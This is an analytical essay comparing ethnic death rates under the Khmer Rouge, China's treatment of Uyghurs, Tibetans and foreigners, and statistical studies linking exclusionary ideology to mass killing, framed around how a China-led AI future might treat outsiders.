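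The demographer Heuveline reconstructed Cambodia's population many times, varying the uncertain inputs each time. In 95 percent of these reconstructions, the death toll was between 1.2 and 2.8 million, with a median of 1.9 million. He told the journalist Bennett Murray that such a wide range has almost no value but is at least honest. *The Demography of Genocide in Southeast Asia*, by the historian Ben Kiernan (2003), gives a much narrower range of 1.67 to 1.87 million, which spans a few best guesses but leaves out the uncertainty in each.

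Kiernan reaches the lower figure by adding up separate estimates for each group, which he set out in his book *The Pol Pot Regime*. The largest groups, and some smaller ones that matter to the argument, are these:

| Group | Population, April 1975 | Deaths | Death rate | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rural Khmer already under Khmer Rouge rule | 4.5 million | 675,000 | 15% | Moderate; scaled up from survivors' accounts |
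| Other rural Khmer | 600,000 | 150,000 | 25% | Moderate, for the same reason |
| Urban Khmer | 2 million | 500,000 | 25% | Moderate; another estimate for all city-dwellers is 33% |
| Chinese | 430,000 | 215,000 | 50% | Fairly weak; a round figure |
| Cham | 250,000 | 90,000 | 36% | Disputed, mainly because of the 1975 population |
| Vietnamese who had not left | 20,000 | 20,000 | About 100% | Good on the rate, weak on the number |
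| Highland peoples | 60,000 | 9,000 | 15% | Weak |

Death toll estimates based on what survivors report about their relatives can miss the worst-hit families, because a family in which everyone died has nobody left to interview.

The Cham died at nearly twice the rate of the Khmer, but about four-fifths of all the dead were Khmer. An average death rate of 18.7 percent among 7.1 million Khmer gives about 1.33 million dead, while 36 percent of 250,000 Cham is 90,000, so nearly 15 Khmer died for every Cham. If the Cham had died at the same rate as the Khmer, they would have lost about 47,000 people. A theory of ethnic persecution has to explain the other 43,000 deaths.

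The figure of 43,000 deaths depends on how many Cham there were to begin with. Kiernan started from a 1955 electoral roll that listed 29,786 Cham men, estimated a total of 152,000 Cham in that year, and applied national growth rates to reach about 250,000 in 1975. Slow growth would have brought the population to 260,000 by January 1979. Working back from a 1982 count, he found at most 175,000 survivors, including refugees abroad. That left 85,000 deaths. He added 5,000 for old, sick and very young people who would have died in those years anyway but probably died sooner because of the regime.

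The historian Michael Vickery thought that there were only about 191,000 Cham in 1975 and that the population then fell by 11,000 or somewhat more. His starting figure and Kiernan's other numbers together give about 24,000 deaths, or 12 percent, lower than the death rate among the Khmer. The researcher Ysa Osman put the Cham population much higher, at 700,000, and the deaths at 500,000 or more.

Kiernan has better evidence than Osman for the size of the Cham population. Counts from 1874, 1936 and 1955, once corrected, all put the Cham at about 3 percent of Cambodia's population, which fits Kiernan's figure and rules out Osman's. Officials in 1955 were still repeating the total from 1936, which may explain why other estimates were too low.

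The Phnom Penh Post's *KRT releases demographic survey results* reports that experts working for the tribunal also found death rates of 36 percent for the Cham and 18.7 percent for the Khmer. These match Kiernan's figures exactly, so the experts probably took them from him instead of confirming them independently.

The Chinese had a higher death rate than the Cham, even though China was the regime's most important ally. Cultural Survival, an organisation for indigenous peoples' rights, argues that the regime did not single out the Chinese for execution by race. Most of them lived in towns, and the Khmer Rouge gave all deported townspeople harder work and less food than villagers. This explains much of the toll, but not why Chinese townspeople died at perhaps twice the rate of Khmer townspeople. Part of the reason may be that many of the Chinese had been traders with no experience of farming.

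### The expulsion and killing of the Vietnamese

Hostility to the Vietnamese predated the Khmer Rouge. In 1970 Cambodia's anti-communist government, which the Khmer Rouge later overthrew, massacred thousands of ethnic Vietnamese and drove out more than 200,000. Many Khmer remembered that Vietnam had once annexed the Mekong delta from Cambodia and feared it would take the rest of the country.

The Khmer Rouge at first expelled the remaining Vietnamese by boat and truck, under agreements with Vietnam's government. Kiernan puts the number expelled at 150,000. The authorities did not let their Khmer spouses leave, so some Vietnamese stayed to keep their families together. The ECCC found that the expulsions continued until late 1976 and that from April 1977 the policy was to destroy the Vietnamese who remained.

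Party officials had been listing Vietnamese residents since 1975, and they treated Vietnamese ethnicity as passing from mother to child. In mixed families, they killed a Vietnamese wife and her children but spared her Khmer husband, while they killed a Vietnamese husband but spared his Khmer wife and their children. Membership was as closed as under the Nuremberg Laws, since a child's fate depended on which parent was Vietnamese and a small child could hardly have been a spy or a class enemy.

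The death rate of nearly 100 percent applies only to the roughly 20,000 Vietnamese who remained in Cambodia after the regime had expelled the others. About 12 percent of all the Vietnamese living there in April 1975 died at the regime's hands, and the rest survived because a neighbouring state took them in.

### The raids into Vietnam

The Khmer Rouge also killed Vietnamese people in Vietnam. Border clashes began in May 1975, and in 1977 Cambodian troops started raiding Vietnamese villages and killing civilians. The worst massacre took place between 18 and 30 April 1978 at Ba Chuc, a small town a few kilometres inside Vietnam. Soldiers shot, stabbed and clubbed people to death in their homes and in the temples where they had taken shelter. Vietnam's government counted 3,157 dead. It had a strong motive to publicise the massacre, but the scale is not in serious doubt, because a memorial at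 the site holds more than 1,100 skulls.

The following month, Phnom Penh radio told Cambodians that each of them should kill 30 Vietnamese. It said that at that rate, 2 million soldiers would be more than enough to kill Vietnam's 50 million people, and 6 million Cambodians would still be left. The broadcast may have been meant mainly to raise morale, but it did not distinguish Vietnam's soldiers from its civilians or its workers from its rulers, although a communist government might have been expected to make both distinctions.

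The raids were also disastrous for the regime. Vietnam, which had one of the most experienced armies in the world, invaded in force on 25 December 1978 and took Phnom Penh two weeks later. Leader Maynard's argument about ideology and misjudgment seems to fit Pol Pot well.

### The tribunal's judgment

On 16 November 2018, the ECCC convicted Nuon Chea, Pol Pot's deputy, of genocide against the Vietnamese and the Cham, and Khieu Samphan, the former head of state, of genocide against the Vietnamese only. Both received life sentences, which also covered crimes against humanity and war crimes.

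The judges found that the killers at two security centres had intended to destroy the Cham, but could not establish that either defendant, Nuon Chea or Khieu Samphan, shared this intent. They convicted Nuon Chea because he had authority over the killers and at least had reason to know what they were doing. Khieu Samphan's office was largely ceremonial, and the judges were not satisfied that he could have prevented or punished the killings.

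Nuon Chea died on 4 August 2019, before the court could hear his appeal. The appeal judges said in the ECCC's *Decision on Urgent Request concerning the Impact on Appeal Proceedings* (2019) that his death had ended the case against him but left the trial court's findings in place. They did not say whether they agreed with those findings, according to The Cambodia Daily's *Nuon Chea’s Genocide Conviction Stands, but ‘Final Judgement’ Left Unsaid*. No appeal court has therefore ruled on the finding of genocide against the Cham.

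In September 2022 the ECCC announced that its appeal judges had upheld Khieu Samphan's conviction for genocide against the Vietnamese. Ciorciari points out in *Introductory Note to Case 002/02 Against Khieu Samphan* that this is the tribunal's only final conviction for genocide.

Neither genocide conviction covers the Khmer majority, because the Genocide Convention leaves out killings based on class or politics. Many Cambodians call everything the regime did to them genocide, and Killean (2022), in *Symposium on the ECCC*, and other observers have discussed the gap between this usage and the legal definition. The judgment also does not establish why the leaders wanted to destroy the Vietnamese, since the law requires proof of intent but not of motive.

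### Race, class or security?

Historians have disagreed about that motive since the 1980s. Kiernan argues that the leaders' ideas about race mattered more than their ideas about class. He relies on interviews with about 500 Cambodians, the regime's documents and broadcasts, and the difference in death rates between ethnic groups.

Most victims were Khmer, so Kiernan also has to explain their deaths. In 1978 the leadership turned on the people of the East Zone, next to Vietnam, and killed perhaps 100,000 or more of them. According to Green Left's *Apocalypse 1975-79*, a review of his book, the regime dismissed many of its Khmer victims as having "Vietnamese minds" in Khmer bodies. This language is racial, but the leaders applied it to people whose ancestry was not in question, so it could equally be evidence that they cared most about loyalty.

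Vickery saw the revolution as a revolt of poor peasants against the towns, which the party's leaders followed as much as they led. The refugees he interviewed in camps on the Thai border in 1980 described very different conditions from one region to another, which is hard to reconcile with a single racial plan from the centre. His low figure for Cham deaths also supports his view, but it is one of the weaker parts of his case.

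Steve Heder, who interviewed many refugees and former Khmer Rouge officials, takes the party's communism more seriously than Vickery does. He argues that officials killed members of minorities after labelling them class enemies or traitors, a practice they had learned from Marxism-Leninism. In his view, the Cham suffered because they resisted collectivisation and the ban on their religion, and the Vietnamese because the party was at war with Vietnam.

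The timing supports Heder's view. The party scattered the Cham after they had rebelled, and it began to kill Vietnamese residents as the border war grew worse. Its leaders also trusted highlanders enough to often choose them as bodyguards, which would be strange for a party that believed in Khmer racial supremacy. The highland peoples had a death rate no higher than that of the best-treated Khmer and, if Kiernan's figures are right, were more likely to survive than Khmer from Phnom Penh.

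But fear of Vietnam cannot explain why officials killed a Vietnamese woman's children and spared the children of a Vietnamese man. They must also have believed that loyalty is inherited, which is close to what Kiernan means by racism. Most plausibly, war and rebellion determined which peoples the leaders feared, and descent then determined which individuals they killed. The leaders could do this without adopting a doctrine that ranked peoples, and their existing doctrine gave Vietnamese villagers no protection once they had decided that all Vietnamese were enemies.

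## China today: what it says about humanity and how it treats outsiders

The Chinese Communist Party, which armed and financed the Khmer Rouge, still governs about 1.4 billion people, whereas Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union, imperial Japan and Democratic Kampuchea no longer exist. Writers on AI strategy discuss the party more than any other autocracy because China is the only country besides the United States with labs building near-frontier AI.

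The Chinese Communist Party talks about a shared future for all humanity, presses its minorities to merge into one Chinese nation, and deals with foreign countries much as other great powers do. None of this shows directly how the party would treat billions of foreigners under its control, because it has never governed a large population that it did not already claim as Chinese.

### A shared future for mankind

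In 2012 the party's outgoing leader, Hu Jintao, urged the world's countries to see themselves as a community of common destiny. His successor, Xi Jinping, made this "community with a shared future for mankind" the main slogan of his foreign policy, and in 2018 the legislature added it to the preamble of the constitution. Chinese officials say it means that countries with different political systems should respect each other's sovereignty, trade for mutual benefit and settle disputes by talking.

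This universalism is far more modest than Lenin's hope of world revolution. Xi asks foreign governments to leave China's system alone and promises to leave theirs alone in return. He makes this promise to states, so it protects a Kenyan only because Kenya is sovereign. It gives little idea of what a Kenyan could expect if Kenya lost its sovereignty to a dominant China.

Chinese leaders talk about AI in the same way. In July 2025 the premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and offered to share Chinese technology with poorer countries. Xi promoted the organisation again that autumn at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. These offers are weak evidence of regard for foreigners, because a country that is behind gains from rules that make the leading country share. The Soviet Union had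 a similar incentive in 1946, when it proposed banning atomic weapons everywhere while only the United States had them.

The party also has a national doctrine, which is more specific about whom the party serves. Xi told the party congress in 2022 that the party works for the happiness of the Chinese people and the rejuvenation of the Chinese nation, and then added that it also works for human progress. He sometimes describes that nation in terms of descent. In 2017 he told Donald Trump in Beijing that the Chinese were the original people, with black hair and yellow skin, and called themselves descendants of the dragon. Although this was small talk and Chinese law does not rank peoples by ancestry, no Soviet leader would have introduced his country to a foreign guest this way.

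### Detention in Xinjiang

The party once promised minorities much more than it now allows. In 1931 the constitution of the Chinese Soviet Republic, a territory held by Communist rebels, gave non-Chinese peoples the right to secede. After taking power in 1949, the party dropped that right and set up autonomous regions on the Soviet pattern. A 1984 law guaranteed minorities the freedom to use and develop their languages and keep their customs, according to JURIST's *Rights group warns new China law threatens minority protections* (2025). But party officials who answered to Beijing always held the real power in these regions.

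Xinjiang, in the north-west, is home to about 12 million Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people who speak a Turkic language. Riots in its capital killed nearly 200 people in 2009, most of them from China's Han majority, and in 2014 Uyghur attackers killed 31 people at a railway station in the southern city of Kunming. From 2017 the authorities confined Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslims, probably a million or more, in what they called vocational training centres. Courts sent several hundred thousand other people to prison.

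A leaked spreadsheet from one Xinjiang county lists officials' reasons for detaining people, which include wearing a veil, having too many children, applying for a passport and having relatives abroad. In 1937 the NKVD similarly treated foreign contacts as grounds for detention, although it shot most of the people it convicted in the national operations.

According to leaked instructions from 2017, staff were to score inmates on Mandarin, ideology and discipline, and hold them for at least a year. Inmates could therefore improve their chances of release by becoming more like the citizens the state wanted, which no Jew in a German camp could do. But many left only for prison or for factory jobs they could not refuse.

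On 31 August 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that China's abuses in Xinjiang might amount to crimes against humanity. It found credible signs of forced birth control. Doctors in Xinjiang performed 243 sterilisations per 100,000 people in 2018, compared with 32 in China as a whole, and the birth rate fell by nearly half between 2017 and 2019. Human Rights Watch, in *China* (2026), says the repression does amount to crimes against humanity. In 2021 the Uyghur Tribunal, an unofficial panel in London, decided that the birth controls amounted to genocide, but it had no evidence of mass killing.

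Beijing told the UN office that its findings were disinformation spread by anti-China forces. It said that the centres had stopped terrorism and that all the trainees had graduated by the end of 2019. It attributed the fall in births to later marriage and to applying the same family-planning limits to Uyghurs as to Han. This explanation may be partly true, because Uyghurs had larger families and equal limits would affect them more. But it does not rebut the evidence that officials enforced the limits by threatening women with detention.

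In October 2022 the UN Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17 against debating the report. Several Muslim countries, including Indonesia and Pakistan, voted with China. Four years after the report appeared, Chinese officials had still faced no serious scrutiny at the UN, according to Chinese Human Rights Defenders' *China* (2026). Many governments already think criticising China would do them too much harm, even though China is far from dominating the world.

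On the scale of fates, the policy in Xinjiang combines forced assimilation with forced labour and mass imprisonment. The government wants far fewer Uyghur births and a much weaker Uyghur culture, but it has shown no sign of wanting to kill the Uyghurs or drive them out. It has gone no further even though its police control the region completely and no foreign army could intervene.

### Tibetan boarding schools and the ethnic unity law

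In Tibet the state relies more on schools. UN experts estimated in 2023 that about a million Tibetan children attended state boarding schools, where they learned mostly in Mandarin. ISHR's *UN experts warn new 'ethnic unity' law in China* (2026) reports that two UN committees urged China that year to abolish what they called a coerced boarding system and to reopen schools that taught in minority languages. Chinese officials reply that boarding is voluntary and that scattered herding villages cannot support good schools. The scattered villages are a fair argument for some boarding schools, but parents have little choice where the authorities have closed the local ones.

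On 12 March 2026 the National People's Congress passed a Law on Promoting Ethnic Unity and Progress by 2,756 votes to three, with three abstentions, according to JURIST's *China passes ‘ethnic unity’ law critics say threatens minority rights*. It took effect on 1 July. Officials had already tried its approach in Tibetan and Mongolian areas, and the law extended it to the whole country. When officials switched some lessons in Inner Mongolia from Mongolian to Mandarin in 2020, parents protested and kept their children at home.

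*Comparison chart* (Wei, 2026) compares the law's two drafts with the final text. Article 5 declares all ethnic groups equal and bans discrimination, and Article 8 keeps regional autonomy. But schools must use Mandarin as their basic language of teaching, a requirement that drafters added between September and December 2025. Bilingual public signs must display Mandarin more prominently. Parents must teach their children to love the Communist Party and must not give them ideas harmful to ethnic unity. The state also promises to protect the study and use of minority languages, though according to an analysis quoted in Language Log's *Language Policy at the Chinese National People’s Congress (NPC)* (2026), the aim is to save these languages from oblivion rather than keep them in daily use.

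The law's preamble calls the Chinese nation a *mingyun gongtongti*, a community of common destiny. The party uses the same phrase in its slogan about mankind, where the official English is now "shared future". The preamble describes the Chinese nation as having blended bloodlines, common beliefs and connected cultures, and the law aims to make its members more alike. In foreign policy, the party pairs the phrase with promises to respect every civilisation. The repeated wording proves little, since officials may simply like the phrase. But the party applies a stricter idea of community to peoples within its borders than to those outside them, and if it ruled the world, everyone would be within them.

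Eight UN experts wrote to Beijing in April 2026 that the law could turn temporary or experimental regional measures into permanent national duties, and that officials might punish parents for teaching their children only their own culture, language or religion. Chokyi reports in *UN Human Rights Chief Calls on China to Repeal Ethnic Unity Law* that Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, called on China in June to repeal it.

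Beijing's fullest reply is *Unity doesn't mean uniformity* (2026), published by the state news agency Xinhua. Its experts say that the law seeks unity without uniformity, that the United States, Britain, France and Japan have also promoted a common language, and that Western governments learned to rank civilisations through colonial expansion. The comparison is partly fair, since French schools in the nineteenth century punished children for speaking Breton, and few people would call France in 1900 an ethnonationalist autocracy. But Bretons could vote, publish and campaign for their language, while Tashi Wangchuk, a Tibetan shopkeeper who asked for the Tibetan-language schooling that Chinese law promised, spent five years in prison on a charge of inciting separatism.

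Nye (2026) argues in *Ethnic Unity Law Enforces Mandatory Assimilation* that the law imposes a national identity centred on the Han. If so, groups that are equal before the law still have to change by different amounts. A Han child in Shanghai already speaks the required language and learns the required history at home, while a Uyghur child has to give up much more to meet the same standard.

### Who can become Chinese

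Chinese law counts Uyghurs and Tibetans as members of the Chinese nation whether or not they want to be, but foreigners who want to join it almost never can. The nationality law lets foreigners apply if they have close Chinese relatives, have settled in China or have other legitimate reasons, but the 2010 census counted only 1,448 naturalised citizens. The United States naturalises several hundred thousand people in a typical year. Some people in debates about AI prefer American dominance, arguing that a foreigner can at least imagine becoming an American.

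Membership in the Chinese nation is thus compulsory for minorities inside the country and nearly closed to everyone else. This doesn't show which rule the party would apply to Brazil or Nigeria if it controlled them. It might treat their people as new minorities and teach them Mandarin. It might equally decide that they could never be Chinese and leave their languages alone, because it would have no nation to build there. Leaving them alone would be better for their cultures, but the people would remain permanent subjects.

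People the party treats as Chinese by descent may have less freedom than those it treats as foreigners. The new law instructs the state to strengthen Taiwanese people's sense of belonging to the Chinese nation and to keep up ties with Chinese people overseas. Human Rights Watch's *China draft ethnic unity law tightens ideological control* (2025) criticises the draft for demanding ideological conformity outside China. Gui Minhai, a bookseller of Chinese origin with Swedish citizenship, disappeared from Thailand in 2015, reappeared in Chinese custody and later received a ten-year sentence.

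Article 63 extends the law to organisations and individuals anywhere outside mainland China whose acts aimed at China undermine ethnic unity or create ethnic division. Legal scholars disagree about how much this changes. Clarke, in *Extraterritorial criminal liability*, points out that it may only restate existing liabilities in Chinese law. Cheng (2026), in *China's Law on Promoting Ethnic Unity and Progress and Extraterritorial Jurisdiction*, is more worried because Article 63 lacks two limits found in China's ordinary criminal law, which covers foreigners' acts abroad only if they carry a minimum sentence of at least three years and are also crimes where they were committed. A vice justice minister defended the article as normal international practice.

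China cannot lawfully arrest anyone in another country without that country's permission, so a Norwegian who campaigns for Tibet is in little danger at home. Cheng expects the article to work mainly by frightening people into silence. But the Norwegian's safety depends on Norway's own police and courts, and Beijing has already claimed the right to punish what he says. This claim is a better guide than the slogans about mankind to how the party might treat foreign critics if no independent state could protect them.

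Officials have also recommended their methods to others. *The Global Implications of China's "Ethnic Unity" Law* (Criner and Szadziewski, 2026) reports that in 2019 the diplomat Jiang Duan told delegates in Geneva that China's experience in Xinjiang "can be introduced to other countries". In Xinhua's *China's law on ethnic affairs takes effect* (2026), a professor offers the new law as a practical reference for multi-ethnic countries. Both were defending Chinese policy against criticism, so their remarks don't amount to a plan, but they do suggest that officials see this way of handling minorities as generally sound rather than as an emergency measure for one province.

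### Lending, aid and coercion abroad

China's dealings with poorer countries have benefited many foreigners. Between 2000 and 2021, its state banks and agencies committed more than a trillion dollars in loans and grants to developing countries, much of it for railways, ports and power stations that Western lenders would not finance. Chinese medical teams have worked in Africa since 1963. In May 2025, when the United States was leaving the World Health Organization, China pledged the organization $500 million over five years.

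A Chinese company leased the Sri Lankan port of Hambantota for 99 years in 2017, and critics often cite the deal when they accuse Beijing of luring poor countries into debt to seize their assets. Researchers who studied the deal found that Sri Lanka had sought the lease to raise dollars, that it owed most of its debt to other lenders, and that it still owed the port loans afterwards. Chinese lenders do protect themselves carefully, often with secret contracts and claims on a borrower's export revenue. They pursue their own commercial interests, and some of the benefits to borrowers are a by-product.

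Beijing can also be harsh when foreigners displease it. It imposed heavy tariffs on Australian barley and wine in 2020 after Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19. It jailed two Canadians for more than a thousand days after Canada arrested a Chinese executive, and let them go within hours of her release. Chinese ships have rammed Philippine boats in disputed waters. China also presses other governments to return Uyghurs who have fled. Thailand sent 40 back in February 2025, although the European Court of Human Rights had earlier ruled that Bulgaria could not return Uyghurs to China because they risked ill-treatment there.

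Most of these acts are much milder than what other great powers have done. China has not fought a major war since 1979, when it invaded Vietnam partly to punish it for overthrowing the Khmer Rouge. Since then, the United States has invaded Iraq and Afghanistan, and Russia has invaded Ukraine.

But the loans and the restraint are weak evidence of whether China's government cares about foreigners for their own sake. It has practical reasons for both, since it needs foreign customers, oil, ore and votes at the UN, and it faces a nuclear-armed rival with many allies. A government in that position would build Kenya a railway if the terms were good, whether or not it cared about Kenyans.

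Expensive acts that bring little in return would be better evidence. In the early 1970s China was poorer than many African countries, yet it gave Tanzania and Zambia an interest-free loan for an 1,860-kilometre railway and sent tens of thousands of workers to build it. Even this brought political gains, because African votes helped Beijing win China's UN seat in 1971. China's generosity abroad also did not reflect a general concern for human life, since the government had exported grain during the famine after the Great Leap Forward.

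Nazi Germany shows that a state's conduct before it is dominant can be a very poor guide to its conduct afterwards. In the 1930s it bought grain and other farm goods from Yugoslavia, often at prices above the world market. In 1941 it invaded, and its army shot thousands of hostages. Anyone in Belgrade who had judged German intentions by the terms of trade would have been disastrously wrong. Nothing in China's doctrine resembles Hitler's plans for the Slavs, but its trade terms are no better a guide than Germany's were to what it would do if it were dominant.

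### Would a future led by the party be good on average?

*How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, an essay by an Australian, is one of the few attempts to describe such a future in detail. Its author expects average welfare to be fairly high, since superintelligent planning could make a centralised economy work much better and avoid blunders like the Great Leap Forward. The author mainly worries that moral progress would stop, because liberal societies are better at taking up strange new ideas, such as concern for animals or digital minds. The author blames the party rather than Chinese culture, noting that democratic Taiwan shares much of that culture and does far better. The loss could be enormous if a merely decent civilisation spread through the galaxy instead of an excellent one.

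The essay gives persecuted minorities little weight because they would be so few among trillions. If ten trillion people live in that future, today's 12 million Uyghurs equal about one part in 800,000. The arithmetic is correct for anyone who counts every life equally and adds up welfare.

The step also implies far more than the essay needs. In a world ruled by China, outsiders would include nearly 7 billion of the 8.2 billion people now alive, and they too would make up less than a tenth of one percent of the total, as would the Han alive today. If that is a reason to set aside the treatment of minorities, it is equally a reason to treat the fate of everyone now living as nearly irrelevant, which is much harder to accept.

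In this forecast the future is mostly Han because the party has either assimilated other peoples or left them out of its programmes for settling space and creating digital minds. How much the victims count in the sum therefore depends on what the state did to them. A victorious Nazi Germany could have used the same argument. After murdering or expelling the Slavs, it could have filled the galaxy with contented Germans, and the dead would have been a tiny fraction of the total. Forced assimilation and extermination come out the same in such a sum if equally many happy people follow. The essay concedes that people who value diversity or human rights for their own sake will judge a future under the party much worse.

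Even someone who cares only about the total has a reason to look at Xinjiang, because it is evidence of how the party treats people who have no power over it. If there were a 1 percent chance that a party ruling forever would treat some group the same way, and that group made up 5 percent of ten trillion people, the expected number of victims would be 5 billion, about 400 times the number of Uyghurs alive today. These figures are invented, but the possibility would matter unless the chance were tiny. The group could be religious believers, dissidents or digital minds rather than an ethnic group.

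The essay also mentions that China came last among 24 countries in charitable giving, at 0.03 percent of national income, compared with 1.44 percent in the United States. It rightly gives this little weight. Many Chinese people expect families or the state to do what charities do elsewhere, and scandals have damaged trust in the Chinese Red Cross.

### Sharing, neglect and change

Some readers think the essay is too gloomy. They argue that China's ruling party is still communist in name and that, with unlimited wealth, it might give everyone what they need, while American capitalism might leave a few owners with everything. Xi's campaigns against poverty and inequality give this hope some support. But a commenter under *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* points out that Xi opposes what he calls "welfarism", dislikes benefits that he thinks make people lazy, and prefers to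 invest in industry rather than help consumers during recessions. He might change his mind once AI made welfare cheap.

The argument also depends on the party sharing with foreigners, and its "common prosperity" programme is for China. Another commenter in the same discussion, an American, recalls that people in China seemed puzzled that a country would follow any policy except putting itself first. A few conversations are weak evidence, but they fit the way the party defines its mission. Foreigners would probably get whatever was left after the Chinese people had their share, which might still be a lot if there were enough abundance.

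The essay's author is less confident that the state would look after people it no longer needed. In a reply to a reader, the author writes that once people have no economic use, a government may neglect them unless they keep political power, which requires democracy. The author still thinks the party would probably care enough about its own people to provide for them, but is unsure. Foreigners have more cause to worry, because they can't vote in China and aren't part of the nation the party promises to serve.

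Another objection is that the essay treats the party's present values as permanent, although Chinese leaders' outlook has changed several times in a century. Mao Zedong wanted permanent revolution, Deng Xiaoping opened the economy to foreign capital, and Xi has revived party discipline and national pride. On minorities alone, the party promised a right to secede in 1931, attacked their religions and customs during the Cultural Revolution of 1966–76, gave them legal protection in 1984 and now pursues assimilation. These changes make any forecast from current policy doubtful, but not more hopeful, because the latest change has been for the worse and AI might let one leader preserve his views as earlier leaders could not.

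If one man made the decisions, his private aims could matter more than any of these doctrines. A 2009 US diplomatic cable, later published by WikiLeaks, reports that a professor who had known Xi since their youth considered him a pragmatist driven by ambition and self-protection, not by ideology. Xi has since put far more stress on ideology than the professor's account suggests. He may have believed in it all along, or he may find it useful, and outsiders could learn which only after he no longer needed anyone's support.

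### Anthropic's two scenarios

In May 2026 the American AI company Anthropic, which competes with Chinese laboratories, published *2028*, a policy paper about the US–China contest. It describes two possible futures for 2028. In the better one, the United States and its allies lead by one to two years, while in the other China is only a few months behind. The paper warns that a Chinese lead could strengthen repression around the world. Autocrats elsewhere already use Chinese surveillance technology to stifle dissent, and cheap Chinese data centres and models could give Beijing significant influence over poorer markets.

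Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, replied in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that the two scenarios are a false choice. He shares the concern about surveillance but doubts that selling technology spreads a political system. The internet did not bring democracy to China, Russia or Iran, though Americans once expected it to. He quotes two scholars of internet governance who think Chinese-style networks would not increase repression in countries whose governments are not already authoritarian.

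This is a good answer to the fear that Chinese equipment will turn democracies into dictatorships. It is less reassuring for people who already live under a dictator, because better cameras and software could help him find his opponents. They might also gain from Chinese AI at prices they could afford, which American companies would not offer them. Most foreigners would experience these harms and benefits through their own governments and markets, with Beijing as the supplier.

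Neither Anthropic nor Ding discusses how China would govern foreigners if it dominated them. In Anthropic's worse scenario, the United States still has slightly better models, and other countries keep their independence. A reader in Kenya or Brazil would not learn from Anthropic's paper whether a dominant China would tax them, teach their children Mandarin, share its wealth with them or ignore them.

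## What statistical studies of mass killing show about ideology

A historian of one regime can rarely tell how much its ideology mattered. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union had different doctrines, but they also had different neighbours, economies and leaders. Political scientists have tried to solve this problem by comparing dozens of countries, including many where a war or coup did not lead to mass killing.

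### Harff's study of 126 upheavals

The best-known comparison is Harff's *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust* (2003). The CIA commissioned it in 1998, after President Clinton called for early warning of genocide.

Harff studied only countries already in serious trouble, because almost all recent genocides had begun during or soon after a civil war, revolution or coup. Comparing Rwanda with a peaceful country like Canada would show little beyond that difference. She started with 126 internal wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997. In 35 of them, a government or its armed opponents went on to commit genocide or politicide, the mass killing of people for their political position or class. She wanted to know how those 35 differed from the other 91.

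Her method, the case-control design, comes from medicine. Researchers who want to know what causes a rare disease compare patients with similar people who don't have it, to find earlier differences between them. Harff treated the 35 upheavals that led to mass killing as the patients. She then used a logistic regression to estimate how much each feature of a country changed the odds of mass killing when the other features stayed the same. Her final model had six features.

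| Risk factor | Odds of genocide or politicide multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Autocratic government | 3.4 |
| Earlier genocide or politicide since 1955 | 3.4 |
| Little foreign trade | 2.6 |
| Rulers mainly from an ethnic minority | 2.6 |
| Exclusionary ideology | 2.6 |
| Much upheaval in the previous 15 years | 1.7 |

In the model, a country with an upheaval but none of these risk factors has a 2.8 percent chance of genocide or politicide. An exclusionary ideology alone raises it to 6.9 percent. The same ideology adds more percentage points when other risk factors are present. An autocracy with little trade and a violent recent past, but without such an ideology, has a 30 percent chance, or odds of 0.43. Adding the ideology multiplies those odds by 2.55, Harff's unrounded figure, to 1.09, or a chance of about 52 percent.

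The evidence for this effect is moderate. If ideology made no difference, an association at least this strong would appear by chance about 7 times in 100. The full model correctly classified 26 of the 35 upheavals that led to killing and 66 of the 91 that did not.

The result for trade supports the idea that rulers spare people for instrumental reasons. Harff thinks leaders of isolated countries expect to get away with more. But belonging to many international organisations had no significant effect.

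### The doctrines Harff counted

Harff defines an exclusionary ideology as a belief system with some overriding purpose that justifies restricting, persecuting or eliminating certain categories of people. She put five kinds of government under this heading:

- strict Marxist-Leninist states, such as China, North Korea and East Germany
- states ruled by Islamic law, such as Iran and Saudi Arabia
- rigidly anticommunist regimes, such as Taiwan and South Korea until the 1980s
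- governments that preached ethnic superiority or exclusivity, such as Serbia and apartheid South Africa
- strictly secular nationalist states that kept religious movements out of politics, such as Turkey and Egypt

East Germany and Serbia therefore get the same score. Harff compared all these governments with governments that had no such doctrine, so her result cannot show whether ethnonationalist autocracies are more dangerous than universalist ones.

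Counting the killings on her list would not settle that either, because a fair comparison would also need the number of communist and ethnonationalist governments that went through an upheaval without killing on this scale. Communist governments carried out five of the 37 episodes she lists (she merged some for the statistics), including those in Cambodia and Afghanistan, two of the four deadliest. They share the blame for a sixth, in Angola.

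The coding also depends partly on how governments behaved. Harff left out communist Poland because it tolerated some independent organisations or private business. If milder governments are left out of the category, the link between ideology and killing will look stronger than it would if governments were coded by doctrine alone. A second team repeated her coding, which would catch careless errors but not correct this problem.

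The killings on her list are also hard to divide into ethnic and political ones. Of the 37 episodes, 25 were politicides, but in 13 of those the victims came from particular ethnic or religious communities. Harff classes Iraq's campaign against the Kurds in the late 1980s as a politicide, because the government attacked rural supporters of two Kurdish parties while other Kurds served in its army and civil service.

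### Later studies

In 2011 Hazlett's *New Lessons Learned* pointed out a flaw in the timing of Harff's data. For upheavals that led to mass killing, Harff had used data from the year before the killing, which could be many years into a war, but for most of the others she had used data from around the time the upheaval began. Her model therefore partly compared old crises with new ones. It was also useless for forecasting, since an analyst would have to know when a genocide was going to start to pick the right year.

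Hazlett corrected this by describing every country in the year before its upheaval began. Two of the six warning signs, an earlier genocide and rule by an ethnic minority, then lost their predictive power. Ideology became a stronger predictor. Its odds ratio rose to about 3.7, and chance would now produce such a result only about 2 times in 100. Autocracy and lack of trade also remained predictive.

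He then built a different model on the assumption that governments kill for strategic reasons when they feel threatened. It included the size of the army, the limits on the leader's power, and whether the upheaval had begun as a war. Ideology's effect grew several times larger once the model accounted for these circumstances, although it should have shrunk if ideology were only a pretext. The size of that increase is unreliable, because a model with nine predictors and only about 33 cases of mass killing can easily exaggerate effects, but there is no sign that strategy makes ideology irrelevant.

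All these results are correlations, and ideology could be partly a symptom of other troubles. *State Context and Exclusionary Ideologies*, a study of 159 countries between 1955 and 2009, links the arrival of exclusionary ideologies to independence, irregular changes of government and threats to the political elite. Mass killing is also more likely under these conditions. Harff and Hazlett controlled for past upheaval, but a single score covering 15 years is a crude measure of it.

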